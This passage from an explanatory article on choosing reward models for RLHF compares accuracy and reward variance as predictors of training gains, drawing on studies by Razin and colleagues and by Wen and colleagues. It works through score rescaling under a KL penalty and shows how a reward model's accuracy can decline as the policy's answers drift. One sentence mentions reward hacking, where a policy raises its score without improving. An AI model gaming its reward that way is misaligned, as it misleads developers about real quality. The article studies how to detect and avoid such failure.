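The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

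After one epoch, variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gain in ground-truth reward, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. A combination of variance and accuracy reached 0.83. None of these correlations is significant, because with only six reward models the threshold is 0.89.

The first five models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's answers, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two effects. It proves that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have this problem.

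High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, the ground-truth reward did not rise to match.

### Dividing every score by 100

The accuracy measures stay the same when all the scores are divided by the same positive number. As an example, we can divide all the scores by 100 for the three rated pairs from the first section, which have preference margins of 1, 3 and 4. We count the last two pairs as the hard subset. For the variance, we assume that the policy gives the two answers in the first pair equally often.

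| | Original scores | Scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gaps | +1.7, +0.1, −1.4 | +0.017, +0.001, −0.014 |
| Plain accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Margin-weighted accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Hard-example accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Advantage of the better answer in pair 1 | 0.85 | 0.0085 |
| Variance for pair 1 | 0.72 | 0.000072 |

The order within each pair, the weights and the hard subset all stay the same, so the three accuracies do not change. Harm-aware accuracy would not change either, because the policy's average score shrinks by the same factor.

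The training signal becomes 100 times weaker, so without a KL penalty and with the same small learning rate, the policy would take 100 times as long to follow the same path.

With a KL penalty of fixed strength, dividing the scores by 100 also changes the final policy that training produces. For example, a policy might start with two equally likely answers whose scores differ by 1, with a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.5. The policy that best balances score against penalty then gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of $\sigma(1/0.5)$, or 88%. After the division, this probability falls to $\sigma(0.01/0.5)$, or 50.5%.

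Developers can undo such a uniform change by multiplying the scores or normalizing them, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing variances. Normalizing over a whole dataset doesn't solve the problem if a reward model separates some answers widely but barely separates those that the policy gives. For example, scores of −3 and 5 for two rare answers can make the overall spread large while the policy's usual answers score 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. An evaluator should therefore normalize the scores first and then measure the variance on the policy's own answers.

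### Accuracy during training

The experiment by Razin and colleagues also shows how much accuracy can depend on the source of the answers. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving.

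Wen and colleagues found less reason to use the policy's own answers. Compared with the original RewardBench answers, these answers slightly improved the prediction for PPO (from 0.610 to 0.648) but worsened it for best-of-N (from 0.753 to 0.644). The disagreement with Razin and colleagues may come from the choice of reward models. Wen and colleagues' models all learned from the same answers, so a model that was more accurate on one source of answers was probably more accurate on the other too. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training answers, which made the two accuracies diverge.

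Both teams measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers change during RLHF. As they move away from the reward model's training data, the reward model's accuracy on them can fall even though its parameters stay the same. Suppose the reward model is right on 72% of pairs from the starting policy, 65% halfway through training and 54% near the end. Its accuracy on a fixed test set would stay the same throughout, so the developer wouldn't notice that the scores had become almost useless.

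To detect such a decline, a developer can save the policy at several points, draw new pairs from each version and have people or a trusted judge label them. Accuracy may fall partly because a better policy produces more close pairs. Reweighting the results to a common mix of preference margins, as described earlier, removes that effect. If accuracy still falls, the reward model is judging unfamiliar answers less accurately, and the developer can stop training the policy or retrain the reward model on the new pairs.

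### Choosing a measure for each use

The studies conflict partly because they use the reward model differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and leaves the policy unchanged. The DPO experiment also used only the order, with answers the policy had generated before training. In PPO and RLOO, the size of the scores matters and the answers change during training.

There is good evidence that plain accuracy predicts best-of-N results, especially when it is measured on prompts that resemble the intended task and with more than two answers per prompt. There is some evidence that plain accuracy on human preferences predicts the results of DPO on ranked answers, though accuracy in the weakest category is also worth checking. For reinforcement learning, accuracy helps reject bad reward models. Accuracy and variance on the policy's own answers are the most promising measures for choosing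 among the rest, but the evidence comes from few reward models.

Hard-example accuracy can help when most reward models do well on ordinary pairs, but its value depends on the selection rule. None of these experiments tested margin-weighted accuracy directly. The confidence weights in *RMB* did not improve its predictions of best-of-N results. Harm-aware accuracy predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but only for some policies.

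When two reward models remain close in accuracy, a short training run with each is a better test than measuring their accuracy more precisely. The developer should judge the resulting policies by something other than the two reward models, and repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.
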